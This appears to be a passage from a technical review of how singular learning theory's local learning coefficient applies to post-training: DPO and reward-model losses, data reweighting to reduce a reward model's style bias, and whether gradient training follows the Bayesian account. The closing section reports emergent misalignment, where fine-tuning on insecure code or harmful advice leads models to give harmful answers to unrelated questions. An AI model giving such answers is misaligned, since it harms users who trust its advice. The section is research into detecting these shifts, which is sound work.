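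The closest substitute compares the loss landscape before and after fine-tuning. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) evaluated the loss of LLaMA-3 8B on a grid of perturbed weights and compared the local curvature of the resulting surfaces. After LoRA fine-tuning, the surface for general data had changed by 72% on the paper's measure, but the surface for harmful content by only 13%. The paper interprets this as a sign that fine-tuning leaves safety-relevant structure largely intact. A plot along a few chosen directions can't count constrained directions as the LLC does, and two snapshots can't show whether the change was gradual. But the result suggests that a fine-tuning curve measured on one kind of text could look very different from one measured on another.

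Theory gives some reason to doubt that LoRA fine-tuning has stages like those in pretraining. Ferry and colleagues cite a proof by Jang and colleagues that, under the linear approximation, LoRA training has no local minima worse than the best solution. If so, a plateau early in training would have to be near a saddle or in a region where the loss is flat, rather than at a minimum with its own λ. Bayesian stages could appear only after the approximation breaks down.

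Limited compute doesn't explain the missing curve, at least for small models. A rank-8 adapter on one RoBERTa projection has 12,288 parameters, far fewer than the 3.4 million in the transformer that Hoogland and colleagues tracked during pretraining. Researchers could measure the adapter's local learning coefficient at every checkpoint if they trained with the full network rather than its linear approximation and used the same sentence pairs throughout.

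## Preference learning: reward models and direct preference optimization

Preference learning uses a fixed list of prompts, each with one response that an annotator chose and one that they rejected. Developers can train either a reward model or the language model itself on these pairs. In both cases the loss is based on the likelihood of the annotators' choices, so preference learning meets more of the theory's assumptions than reinforcement learning does. The fit is still imperfect, because the training loss often has no minimum at finite parameter values.

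### Two losses, one likelihood

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability. A person chooses response A over response B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The loss on one pair is the negative log-likelihood of its label:

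−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

This is logistic regression on score differences. If the pairs are drawn independently from the same distribution, the free energy formula applies about as well as it does to supervised fine-tuning.

Reward models also have their own redundancy. Adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the gaps between them, so the bias of the final layer is a free direction and adds nothing to λ. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward functions that differ only by such a shift lead to the same optimal policy.

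Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), removes the separate reward model. It starts from J, the expected reward minus a KL penalty of strength κ. (Rafailov and colleagues write β for κ.) The best policy under J is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/κ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all responses y to the prompt x add up to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it sums over every possible response. But solving for the reward gives

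r(x,y) = κ log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + κ log Z(x),

and the last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the gap. Putting the gap into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

−log σ(κ log [π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − κ log [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]).

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the language model's own log-probabilities supply the scores. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes DPO as binary logistic prediction, with the prompt and two responses as the input and the preference as the label. When the response pairs and reference model are fixed, DPO is ordinary maximum likelihood.

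This likelihood constrains the policy much less than a likelihood of text would. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the data compare only the first two. The policy has two free parameters, but the loss depends only on the ratio of the first two probabilities. If annotators disagree about that pair, λ = 1/2, and the third response can have any probability. As Wills and colleagues point out, both compared responses can become less likely while their ratio shifts toward the preferred one. An LLC estimated on the DPO loss therefore doesn't reflect changes in the probabilities of responses outside the pairs.

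### Gaps that grow without bound

Suppose a fraction η of people would choose A over B. The average loss on that pair is lowest when the gap equals log(η/(1−η)), and the curvature of the loss there is η(1−η). At η = 0.8, the best gap is about 1.39 and the curvature is 0.16. At η = 1, no finite gap minimizes the loss, because increasing the gap always lowers it.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if everyone prefers A to B, the optimal policy under DPO never produces B, however large κ is. Small samples often look unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people would choose A, three annotators all choose it about half the time, and with one label per pair the data always look unanimous. A network that can fit all the labels at once can then lower its training loss indefinitely by widening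 the gaps.

The definition of λ uses the population loss, which can still have a finite minimum if people disagree about which response is better. The sampler uses the training loss, which may have no finite minimum, so λ can exist even when its estimator has no minimum to sample around.

If people really are unanimous, λ breaks down. For one pair whose gap is a single parameter u, the loss is about e^(−u) when u is large, so it is below ε when u exceeds log(1/ε). Under a flat prior, that region has infinite volume. If the prior falls off like e^(−au), the region's prior mass is proportional to ε^a, and the exponent a comes from the prior alone.

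The estimator still returns numbers for this pair. With nβ = 100 and γ = 1, it gives about −66 at a gap of 0, where DPO training starts, −11 at a gap of 2 and −0.1 at a gap of 5, then stays near zero as the gap grows. A researcher could mistake this steep rise and plateau for the end of a developmental stage, although only the gap has changed. Estimates from runs with different penalty strengths κ also aren't comparable, because at the same gap the curvature with respect to the log-probabilities is proportional to κ².

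*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the same flattening in terms of optimization. As the scaled gap grows, the DPO loss becomes less sensitive to further changes. The paper's method to counter this regulates the sensitivity during training, so the loss is no longer one fixed function of the weights.

Runaway gaps are less of a problem for explicit reward models. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that regularization keeps these models' scores finite in practice, and that DPO loses this protection. They propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared error around a finite target. IPO has a unique best policy even when every label agrees, provided the data cover every response that the reference model can produce. However, the squared error is a likelihood only if one treats the yes-or-no labels as noisy real numbers.

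### Preferences that no score can fit

Bradley–Terry also assumes that a single score per response explains all the comparisons. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they will choose A over C 88% of the time. If the true figure is 80%, no set of scores fits, even though the ranking is consistent. Wills and colleagues measure this failure by adding the log-odds around each triangle of responses. The sums are all zero exactly when some set of scores fits. They prove that, if the preference probabilities and the model's predictions stay away from 0 and 1, a nonzero sum implies an excess loss that a larger network cannot remove.

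The model then doesn't contain the truth, so the theory's technical condition can fail. The condition does hold in the idealized case where the network can produce every possible assignment of scores and the gaps between scores stay bounded, because the best gaps are then unique and the logistic loss curves upward strongly enough around them. The scores that a real network can produce form a more irregular set, so this argument doesn't guarantee that the condition holds for a real network.

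A poor fit also matters when the pairs change, as in online variants of DPO, which collect new pairs from the current model during training. If Bradley–Terry holds and the network can represent the preferences, the best gap for each pair is the same whichever pairs the developer collects. By the argument Ji and colleagues used for changes in the data mixture, λ also stays the same unless the frequency of some pairs changes by an unbounded factor. If Bradley–Terry fails, the best compromise depends on which pairs are in the data, so the minimum itself can move. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) finds a similar dependence for IPO and gives an explicit formula in which the best policy depends on both how responses are sampled and the reference model.

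### No LLC curve for preference training

No published study appears to have measured the LLC during DPO or reward-model training. The closest results are about behavior. Li, Wang and Zhao, in *What Do LLMs Learn First?*, find that under DPO, skills for understanding complex prompts develop early, while skills for telling similar responses apart emerge more gradually. This is some reason to look for stages in DPO training. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports abrupt changes in reasoning ability, but between runs with different penalty strengths rather than during a single run.

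A researcher who wanted such a curve could avoid the missing minimum by using a behavioral loss that measures the squared difference between the perturbed model's gaps and the checkpoint's on a fixed set of pairs. Its curvature doesn't vanish just because the gaps are wide, but it still wouldn't measure how the perturbation affects responses outside the chosen pairs.

### Susceptibilities and patterning

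The sampler has been more useful in preference learning for measuring susceptibilities. *Embryology of a Language Model* computed these for single attention heads, but the definition works for any observable φ, meaning any function of the weights, such as the loss on a benchmark. Mix a small amount h of some other data q′ into the training distribution q, so that q_h = (1−h)q + hq′. The susceptibility is

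χ = (1/nβ) d⟨φ⟩_h/dh at h = 0,

where ⟨φ⟩_h is the posterior average of φ under the mixed data.

Measuring this derivative directly would require a new posterior for every change in the data, but there is a shortcut. Mixing in q′ multiplies the posterior weight of each parameter setting w by exp(−nβh ΔL(w)), up to a constant, where ΔL is the loss on q′ minus the loss on q. Differentiating the average gives

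χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

with the covariance taken over the original posterior. One set of samples is therefore enough to estimate the effect of every small change in the data. If q′ is a single training pair, χ is that pair's own susceptibility. When the parameter settings that do badly on a pair also tend to do badly on the benchmark, χ is negative, and giving the pair more weight lowers the benchmark loss.

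This derivation doesn't use λ or singularities, so it applies to preference pairs as well as text. As with the attention heads, choosing the excess loss as φ gives the effect of each training example on the LLC estimate, up to a constant factor.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, reverse the calculation to find the smallest change in the data weights that produces a desired change in the observables. The susceptibilities form a matrix with a row for each observable and a column for each training example. To first order, multiplying this matrix by a change in the data weights gives the change in the observables, so multiplying its pseudo-inverse by the desired change gives the required weight change. With one observable and three examples whose susceptibilities are 1, −1 and 0, lowering the observable by one unit means subtracting 0.5 from the first example's weight, adding 0.5 to the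 second's and leaving the third's unchanged.

Wang and Murfet's first test used the same small two-layer transformer that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. They used susceptibilities to score each token by how strongly it engaged the induction circuit, then retrained the model with the weight of high-scoring tokens set to 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four seeds for each weight. At weight 0, the induction heads almost never formed. At weights 2 and 4, they formed earlier than at weight 1, and models trained at weight 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. The result confirms that the scores pick out relevant tokens, though a circuit would be expected to form poorly without the examples that call for it. Computing the scores took about 500 times as much compute as training the model.

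### Choosing between two bracket algorithms

The second test targets the LLC directly. Small transformers learn to decide whether a string of parentheses is properly nested. The training data exclude strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but aren't properly nested, such as "))((", so a network can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Its answers on the excluded strings show which rule it learned.

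When two solutions have equal loss, the free energy formula favors the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet tried to change this balance by changing the data. They measured susceptibilities on 1,024 strings in 30 trained networks to find strings that affected the two kinds of solution differently, and two types stood out. "Almost nested" strings are valid except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, and they should raise the LLC of the nesting solution. "Almost equal" strings have counts that differ by two and spend most of their length with more closing than opening parentheses. Wang and Murfet expected these to raise the LLC of the counting solution. They built a training set enriched with each type and trained 100 networks on each version of the data.

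| Training data | Change in estimated LLC | Mean accuracy on excluded strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Rises for nesting, barely changes for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Falls for both, more for nesting | 0.497 |

High accuracy means that the networks learned nesting. In both cases, more networks learned the solution whose relative LLC had fallen, and with "almost nested" strings all 100 networks learned to count. But the "almost equal" strings lowered the LLC of the counting solution instead of raising it. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a first-order approximation to hold.

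The experiment is good evidence that susceptibilities can find influential examples, but weaker evidence that λ caused the change, because a teacher who knew nothing about the LLC might choose the same examples. An "almost nested" string breaks the nesting rule only at its end, so the count is the obvious clue. An "almost equal" string has a small difference in counts but breaks the nesting rule for much of its length.

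The argument from λ also has a theoretical problem. Both solutions fit every training string, and the new datasets only make some kinds of string more or less common by limited factors. If we treat each solution as an exact minimum with zero loss, this change doesn't affect the true λ. It changed the estimate at finite sampler settings, and the corresponding effect in the free energy formula belongs to the bounded remainder, not the λ log n term. A bounded effect can still determine which solution is favored, especially when the two are closely matched, but the argument from λ doesn't describe that effect.

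Wang and Murfet propose applying the same idea to competing policies in reinforcement learning, on the basis of the theorem of Elliott and colleagues.

### Debiasing a reward model

Reward models tend to score long and heavily formatted responses too highly. Annotators choose the longer response in 56–63% of pairs across open datasets, but reward models exaggerate this preference. In *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet used patterning to try to reduce this bias by reweighting the training pairs.

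They trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B Instruct, an open-weight Google model, using the Bradley–Terry loss on 74,508 pairs from Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a public preference dataset. To measure the bias, they used RM-Bench, a benchmark with good and bad responses written in plainer and more elaborate styles. The better response has the more elaborate style on the Easy split, the same style as the worse response on Normal, and the plainer style on Hard. The original reward model was right 87.6% of the time on Easy and 42.4% on Hard, which is worse than guessing.

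The observables were the losses on the three splits. The target was to raise the Easy loss and lower the other two, so that style would matter less. Wang and colleagues computed a weight for every training pair and trained a new reward model from scratch on the reweighted data. About 5% of the weights were negative. For those pairs, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses and used the weight's absolute value, a step they describe as a heuristic.

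Across five seeds, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 percentage points (standard error 1.2). The table gives the average changes for the main experiments. A second target used fifteen observables, one for each split in each of five subject areas. For the other models, the researchers reused the weights computed on Gemma 2 9B.

| Model and target | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
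|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, three observables | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fifteen observables | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 | −4.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, three observables | −17.7 | −1.3 | +16.0 | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B, three observables | −16.0 | −1.3 | +13.6 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three observables | −2.1 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |

With three observables, the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. The reward model relied much less on style but became no better at judging content, since accuracy fell slightly on Normal, where style doesn't help. Hard accuracy rose by 36 points on chat but by only 0.3 on code. The weights transferred well to smaller and larger Gemma models but only weakly to Llama, so they reflect something about the model family as well as the data.

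### A side effect and its cause

The three-observable target lowered easy accuracy by 44.1 points on the part of RM-Bench made up of harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right response to these questions is to answer them rather than refuse.

Because patterning gives each pair its own weight, the researchers could look for the cause of the drop in the data. They found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen response was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% of them had negative weights, which swapped the labels so that training rewarded the refusal. When the researchers reset all 2,112 weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points, while the gain on Hard was still 14.6. With the fifteen-observable target, the drop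 was only 1.7 points without this reset, but performance on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, fell more.

This is the most convincing part of the study, because the weights led to a specific explanation and retraining confirmed about two thirds of it.

### How much the sampling contributes

Length alone doesn't explain the weights, whose correlation with the difference in word count is only −0.23. When Wang and colleagues tried weights based purely on length, accuracy rose by 30 points on Hard but fell by 41 on Easy and 9.4 on RewardBench 2. They ran this comparison once, without tuning, and acknowledge that a gentler length correction might do better. They also compare their method with SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model without retraining. SteerRM's best published gains on Hard are 10.3 points in its main configuration and 13.2 when it also uses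 RM-Bench samples, though on different reward models.

The benchmark results are somewhat optimistic because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. The intervention was also far too large for the first-order theory to apply, since the requested changes in the losses were about as large as the losses themselves. The theory gave a direction for changing the weights, but experiments were needed to show that moving so far in that direction would help.

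The researchers drew posterior samples with four SGLD chains of 100 draws each, taken 30 steps apart, and adapted the step size to each weight. They set nβ to 300, about a twentieth of the usual n/log n, and the localization strength γ to 50,000. By the formula for a quadratic loss, a direction then needs a curvature of about 167 to add even 1/4 to an LLC estimate. In much flatter directions, the draws are essentially Gaussian noise around the checkpoint, and to first order a pair's susceptibility depends only on how well its loss gradient aligns with the benchmark's gradient.

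A direct comparison of gradients would therefore be an important baseline. It needs roughly one gradient per pair, whereas the sampling needed 400 loss evaluations per pair and about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs. The study tested neither this baseline nor influence functions, an older method that estimates the effect of each training example from gradients and curvature. So sampling around a preference-trained model can produce useful data weights, but it isn't clear whether their usefulness comes from the posterior's geometry. The researchers also say that the accuracy of such sampling in a model this large lacks good theoretical control.

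The study also provides no evidence about developmental stages, because the researchers sampled around one finished reward model and reported no LLC. The same sampling could be used to estimate the LLC from the training losses alone, without the compute-intensive evaluation of every pair at every draw. Repeating it at successive checkpoints of the 2B model would give the first LLC curve for preference training.

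## Whether gradient training follows the Bayesian account

The free energy formula describes how a posterior shifts as the number of examples n grows. Developers instead train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or by Adam, a variant that rescales the step for each weight. Both methods move a single set of weights in small steps from a starting point. A training run can also pass over the same dataset many times, changing the weights while n stays fixed. The formula can therefore predict training only if the posterior and the weights move through similar solutions in a similar order. Whether they do is so far mostly an empirical question, and the most careful tests used small networks.

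### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, by Zhongtian Chen and four colleagues, proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, whenever training moves quickly from one solution to another, there is some sample size at which the posterior switches between the same two solutions. The converse need not hold, because the posterior can switch between solutions that are far apart or separated by a high barrier in the loss, and training may never make that switch.

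To leading order, two solutions have equal free energy when n/log n equals the rise in λ divided by the fall in loss. A transition that lowers the loss therefore has an antecedent only if λ rises. The hypothesis is weaker than it sounds because it doesn't predict when in training the transition should happen. Even so, it conflicts with stage LM3 of the small language model, where the loss and the estimated λ both fell, unless lower-order terms in the free energy compensate for the fall in λ.

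Chen and colleagues tested whether gradient training follows the Bayesian account, using an 18-parameter network that compresses six input features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Each feature corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and plateaus in the training loss correspond to different arrangements of these arrows. In the pentagon, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and the network does not represent the sixth feature. The pentagon⁺ is the same except that the network outputs a constant estimate for the sixth feature. The hexagon represents all six features.

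| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon⁺ | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The hexagon fixes two weights and a bias that the pentagon leaves free, and each adds one half to the hexagon's local learning coefficient. Given these values and an estimate of the prior's contribution, the free energy formula predicts that the posterior will switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior, they saw the switch between 600 and 700 examples.

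They then trained networks by SGD on 1,000 examples. Some runs started near a four-cornered arrangement and others at samples from the posterior for n = 100. The runs settled on plateaus at the same kinds of arrangement, and in every transition the loss fell and the estimated λ rose. Networks moved from one four-cornered arrangement to another, from a four-cornered arrangement to the pentagon, and from the pentagon to the pentagon⁺.

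But no training run went from the pentagon to the hexagon, which is the clearest transition in the posterior. With 1,000 examples, the same approximation gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 in favor of the hexagon.

The move from pentagon to pentagon⁺ counts in favor of the hypothesis, which only requires the posterior to switch from one to the other at some n. But by the values in the table, that switch happens at about 1,600 examples, more than the training set contained, and by then the hexagon is far more probable than either.

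Chen and colleagues call their analysis inconclusive for two of the transitions between four-cornered arrangements. The predicted sample sizes are so small that whether a switch exists depends on the constant terms. The loss also isn't analytic at these arrangements, so the standard theorem doesn't strictly cover them.

The results better matched a more specific prediction, that each further unit of λ in a sequence of Bayesian transitions should reduce the loss by less. Moving from a four-cornered arrangement to the pentagon lowered the loss by about 0.018 per unit of λ, and moving from the pentagon to the pentagon⁺ lowered it by about 0.005. The other observed sequences also fit this prediction, although many learning processes have diminishing returns.

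### A general solution that later gives way

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a case where two solutions appear in a more surprising order. They trained a transformer with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of 16 pairs (x, y), where y is a noisy linear function of an eight-dimensional x. The coefficients for each sequence came from a fixed list of M tasks.

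A model can solve this problem by memorizing the M tasks and working out which one the sequence comes from, or by using ridge regression, which estimates the coefficients from the sequence and also works for new tasks. For any finite M, memorizing gives the lower loss on the training distribution, but the advantage shrinks as M grows.

With few tasks, the models went straight to memorizing. With 16 to 128 tasks, they first approached ridge regression and then left it, so their loss on new tasks fell and later rose again. With 362 tasks or more, they reached ridge regression and stayed there. Models trained on 182 or 256 tasks ended between memorizing and ridge regression.

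Loss and LLC together explain this pattern. The estimated LLC of the memorizing solution grows with M and exceeds that of ridge regression from about the value of M at which the temporary ridge phase appears. For smaller M, memorizing has both lower loss and lower LLC. For larger M, a Bayesian learner would favor ridge regression at first because of its lower LLC, then switch to memorizing once there were enough examples for the difference in loss to outweigh the difference in LLC.

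This is better evidence than a rising LLC curve alone, because the same two quantities explain how the outcome changes with M. But Carroll and colleagues didn't predict the training step at which any model would switch. They also estimated the LLC of ridge regression from finished models trained on many tasks, not from the checkpoints where ridge regression was temporary. The LLC estimate for memorizing models unexpectedly stops growing above 32 tasks, possibly because these models memorize incompletely.

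The models that never leave ridge regression are harder to explain, because under the free energy formula models should always reach the more accurate solution eventually. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these models may lack capacity, need longer training or have lost some ability to learn, or that gradient training may select solutions by a different, unknown rule, which they call "dynamic internal model selection". Their tradeoff also doesn't cover grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and much later switches to a simpler, general solution with the same loss. Only the smaller terms in the formula could delay such a switch.

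### Paths, starting points and noise

The missing hexagon illustrates how a barrier between two solutions can make gradient training depart from the Bayesian account. The posterior weight on each solution depends only on the region around it, so the barrier doesn't affect it. The barrier's height does affect training, which has to reach a solution by moving the network's parameters along a path.

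Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, calculate how long the crossing takes under Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with equal random noise in every direction. Let h be the height of the barrier and ε the temperature, which is proportional to the learning rate. For a network with d parameters, the average time to leave a solution is proportional to

ε^(λ − d/2) (log 1/ε)^(m−1) e^(h/ε).

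The barrier has a larger effect than λ. If h/ε is 10, the last factor is about 22,000, and halving the learning rate raises it to about 490 million. The network also stays longer at a solution with a lower λ. At ε = 0.01, lowering λ by 5 has the same effect as raising the barrier by 0.23. Under this formula, λ therefore affects training in a way that doesn't depend on the posterior. The proof assumes two separate sets of solutions with equal loss and a single ordinary saddle between them, so it doesn't cover a switch to a solution with lower loss, like the one in the toy model.

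The earlier paper *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) proposed that the time to a transition depends exponentially on the difference in free energy between the two solutions. The relation was weak on modular arithmetic, and a second task didn't show the expected pattern. This isn't surprising, because the difference in free energy leaves out the barrier between the solutions.

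Where no barrier separates the solutions, training might drift towards the simpler ones. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, by Martin Larsson, illustrates this with losses such as a⁴b², which is zero on both axes. The axis a = 0 is simpler, with λ = 1/4, while the axis b = 0 has λ = 1/2. A network that starts on b = 0 should wander along it to the crossing, move onto a = 0 and stay there. Larsson derives the likely limiting motion for general analytic losses but doesn't prove that the process converges to it.

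Neither result covers Adam, and both assume noise of the same strength in every direction, which ordinary SGD doesn't have. If changing a weight doesn't affect the network's output for any input, every example's gradient in that direction is zero, and so is the noise. At an exactly flat point, SGD therefore doesn't explore the free directions that make λ small.

The starting point can matter as much as the noise. In a network made of two multiplied weight matrices, training learns each singular value s of the target separately. Its learned strength a follows τ da/dt = 2a(s − a), where τ sets the timescale. Suppose the target has singular values 1 and 0.5, and both strengths start at 0.001. The larger reaches half its final value at 3.5τ and the smaller at 6.2τ. If the smaller starts at 0.1 instead, it reaches half its final value at 1.4τ, before the larger one, even though the loss function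 and every λ are unchanged.

Filan raised a similar point with Murfet. The scale of the initial weights can change how a network learns, whereas the prior enters the free energy formula only through a bounded term. Murfet hadn't studied the question but speculated that this term could account for the effect. The term is large enough to matter in small experiments. In the toy model, leaving out the prior's contribution moves the predicted switch to the hexagon from about 600 examples to about 445. Elliott and colleagues note that changing the prior can delay a transition or remove it. But if researchers have to choose a different prior for each starting point, the theory no longer predicts much in advance.

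### How defenders reply

One reply is that SGD is closer to Bayesian inference than it looks. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* gives conditions under which SGD approximately samples from a posterior at some temperature. The steps must be small, each batch must be much smaller than the dataset, and the covariance of the gradient noise must vary slowly across parameter space. The last condition is doubtful near singular solutions, because the noise can disappear in some directions there. Levine cites Khan and Rue, who derive SGD and many other optimizers as approximations to a single Bayesian update rule. But an approximation can omit the differences in volume that λ measures.

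Murfet's reply is more modest. He thinks the comparison is most promising when two solutions are close together and training could take either of two next steps. For distant solutions, the outcome depends on the whole training path. Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment fits this modest version at best, because a change in the data can affect the path as well as the LLC estimates.

Researchers can also use the LLC without assuming that training samples from a posterior. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats each checkpoint as the center of its own "local Bayesian model", with the localization term as the prior. Murfet likewise says that the LLC makes sense on its own, as a description of how the loss responds to changes in the weights. This justifies using the LLC to describe a checkpoint, but any claim that training will reach a solution because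 its λ is low still depends on a link between training and the Bayesian posterior.

### Opposing staircases as a mathematical problem

Levine's *Math for AI Safety* lists the missing link between gradient training and the Bayesian account as an open problem for mathematicians, under the name "Opposing staircases". The name refers to plots in which the loss falls in steps while the estimated λ rises in steps. Such plots exist for the toy model of superposition and for Elliott and colleagues' gridworld agents, but no theorem shows that the plots must have this shape.

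Levine suggests starting with deep linear networks because their training equations have exact solutions. From small initial weights, these networks usually learn the largest singular value of the target first, then the next, with a plateau before each drop in the loss. Each plateau except the last is near a saddle, where λ is undefined. The problem is to find a suitable replacement for λ at each saddle, compute it, and prove or disprove that it rises as the loss falls.

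Levine mentions one candidate, the exponent for the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, whether above or below. A short argument suggests that this candidate won't work as it stands. Every saddle has points with higher loss and points with lower loss arbitrarily close to it, so a surface with the same loss as the saddle runs between them. The volume of the region whose loss is within ε of that value therefore can't shrink faster than ε, so the exponent is at most 1 at every saddle and can't keep rising over many stages. With one singular value s and the loss ½(s − ab)², the exponent even falls, from 1 at the saddle a = b = 0 to ½ at the minimum.

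As a first check, Levine proposes running the usual LLC estimator along a simulated staircase. In the same example, with localization strong enough that nβs/γ = 0.5, the quadratic formula gives estimates of about −0.33 at the saddle and 0.25 at the balanced minimum (a = b). The estimate rises only because the sampler finds lower loss near the saddle. A rising staircase of estimates is therefore weak evidence for the theorem Levine asks for.

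### What changes after pretraining

Post-training runs usually start from one pretrained checkpoint and use fewer steps, smaller learning rates and fewer examples than pretraining. No published study appears to have compared their results with samples from a localized posterior, so what follows is inference.

The common starting point makes it easier to compare gradient training with the Bayesian account. If the whole run stays in one region, the relevant posterior is restricted to that region, and the question of which distant solution training will find does not arise. Murfet thinks the comparison is most promising in this situation. But if the region contains only one solution, there is no Bayesian transition to predict.

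A short run also acts somewhat like a prior centered on the starting checkpoint. For a quadratic loss, T steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate η cover a fraction 1 − exp(−ηTμ) of the distance to the minimum along a direction with curvature μ. A Gaussian prior of suitable strength gives a similar fraction, ηTμ/(1 + ηTμ). With η = 0.00001 and 1,000 steps, both fractions are about 1% at a curvature of 1. At a curvature of 100, they are 63% for gradient descent and 50% for the prior. With nβ at 1,090, this prior has a localization strength of about 109,000, far above the values that Lau and colleagues recommend. Most real fine-tuning uses Adam, which moves weights differently, so these numbers are only a guide.

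A short run reproduces only the center of a localized posterior, not its spread. The λ log n term comes from the volume of good parameters, which can affect training only if the run is long enough to explore them. By Larsson's scaling, drift along a set of equally good solutions takes on the order of 1/η² steps, or 10 billion at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. A fine-tuned model may therefore stay close to its starting point without λ having influenced the result.

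Small learning rates also make jumps between solutions rarer. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the logarithm of the time to escape a poor solution is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. If fine-tuning behaves the same way, its smaller learning rates should make it miss even more of the posterior's transitions than pretraining does. However, if the new objective removes a barrier, the network can move downhill without needing to jump.

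With fewer examples, the concentrated prior from pretraining has more influence relative to λ, but training is no less Bayesian. For 1,000 examples, a difference of 7 in λ changes the free energy by only about 48.

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning is the closest thing to an explicit prior. Near the reference model, it is approximately a quadratic form in the weight change, with the Fisher information as its matrix. In a Gibbs posterior it therefore acts like a Gaussian centered on the reference, which brings training closer to the localized Bayesian account. But it leaves the weights free to move in directions that don't affect the model's responses. If its strength κ stays fixed, its influence also grows with n, whereas an ordinary prior matters less as data accumulate. For large n, it is therefore better to treat the penalty as part of the objective.

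The best policy under this penalty is proportional to π_ref exp(reward/κ), which resembles Bayes' rule with the reference model as the prior. However, this is a distribution over responses, while λ describes a distribution over weights. Many weight settings can produce the same best policy, and the formula does not imply that training will find the simplest of them.

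## Abrupt changes already seen in the post-training of language models

Researchers have found some sudden changes during post-training without using the LLC, through methods such as testing a model's behavior at successive checkpoints or following the direction in which its weights move. Because the approximate timing of these changes is known, they could be used to test whether the LLC detects stages in post-training. However, some of them look less sudden on closer inspection.

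### Emergent misalignment in a rank-1 adapter

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a model that produces this effect. They added one rank-1 LoRA adapter to one of the 48 layers of Qwen2.5-14B and trained it on harmful advice. The share of misaligned answers to general questions reached 9.5% with sports advice, 16% with medical advice and 21.5% with financial advice.

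A rank-1 adapter changes its layer's output along only one direction, so researchers can follow that direction through training. Turner and colleagues found that the direction forms within a narrow window of steps. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the transition appears both in the adapter's weights and in how misalignment responds to scaling. The scaling test multiplies the adapter's effect at a given checkpoint. A larger multiple should reveal misalignment if the harmful direction has formed but is still too weak to affect behavior.

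*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with risky financial advice. It measured turning as the cosine between two arrows, drawn from the current adapter vector to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine is −1 on a straight path and +1 if the path doubles back. A value near 0 is ambiguous, because random steps in a high-dimensional space are also nearly at right angles.

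The adapter turned sharply around step 200. The gradient norm had only a brief spike at about the same step, which the researchers consider spurious. They conclude that the turn doesn't track misalignment. However, they measured the turn in a rank-1 adapter and misalignment in a rank-32 run, so they haven't shown that the turn fails to track misalignment within a single run. When they trained the model on safe advice and then on risky advice again, the sharp turn did not recur.

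At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment and protect the model from further risky data. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, which seriously confounded the result. After the researchers matched the lengths, risky data could misalign the model again.

Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that behavior changes well after the gradient norm peaks. Training already computes the gradient norm, so using it as an early warning requires no extra computation. The LLC would improve on this warning only if it changed earlier or gave fewer false alarms.

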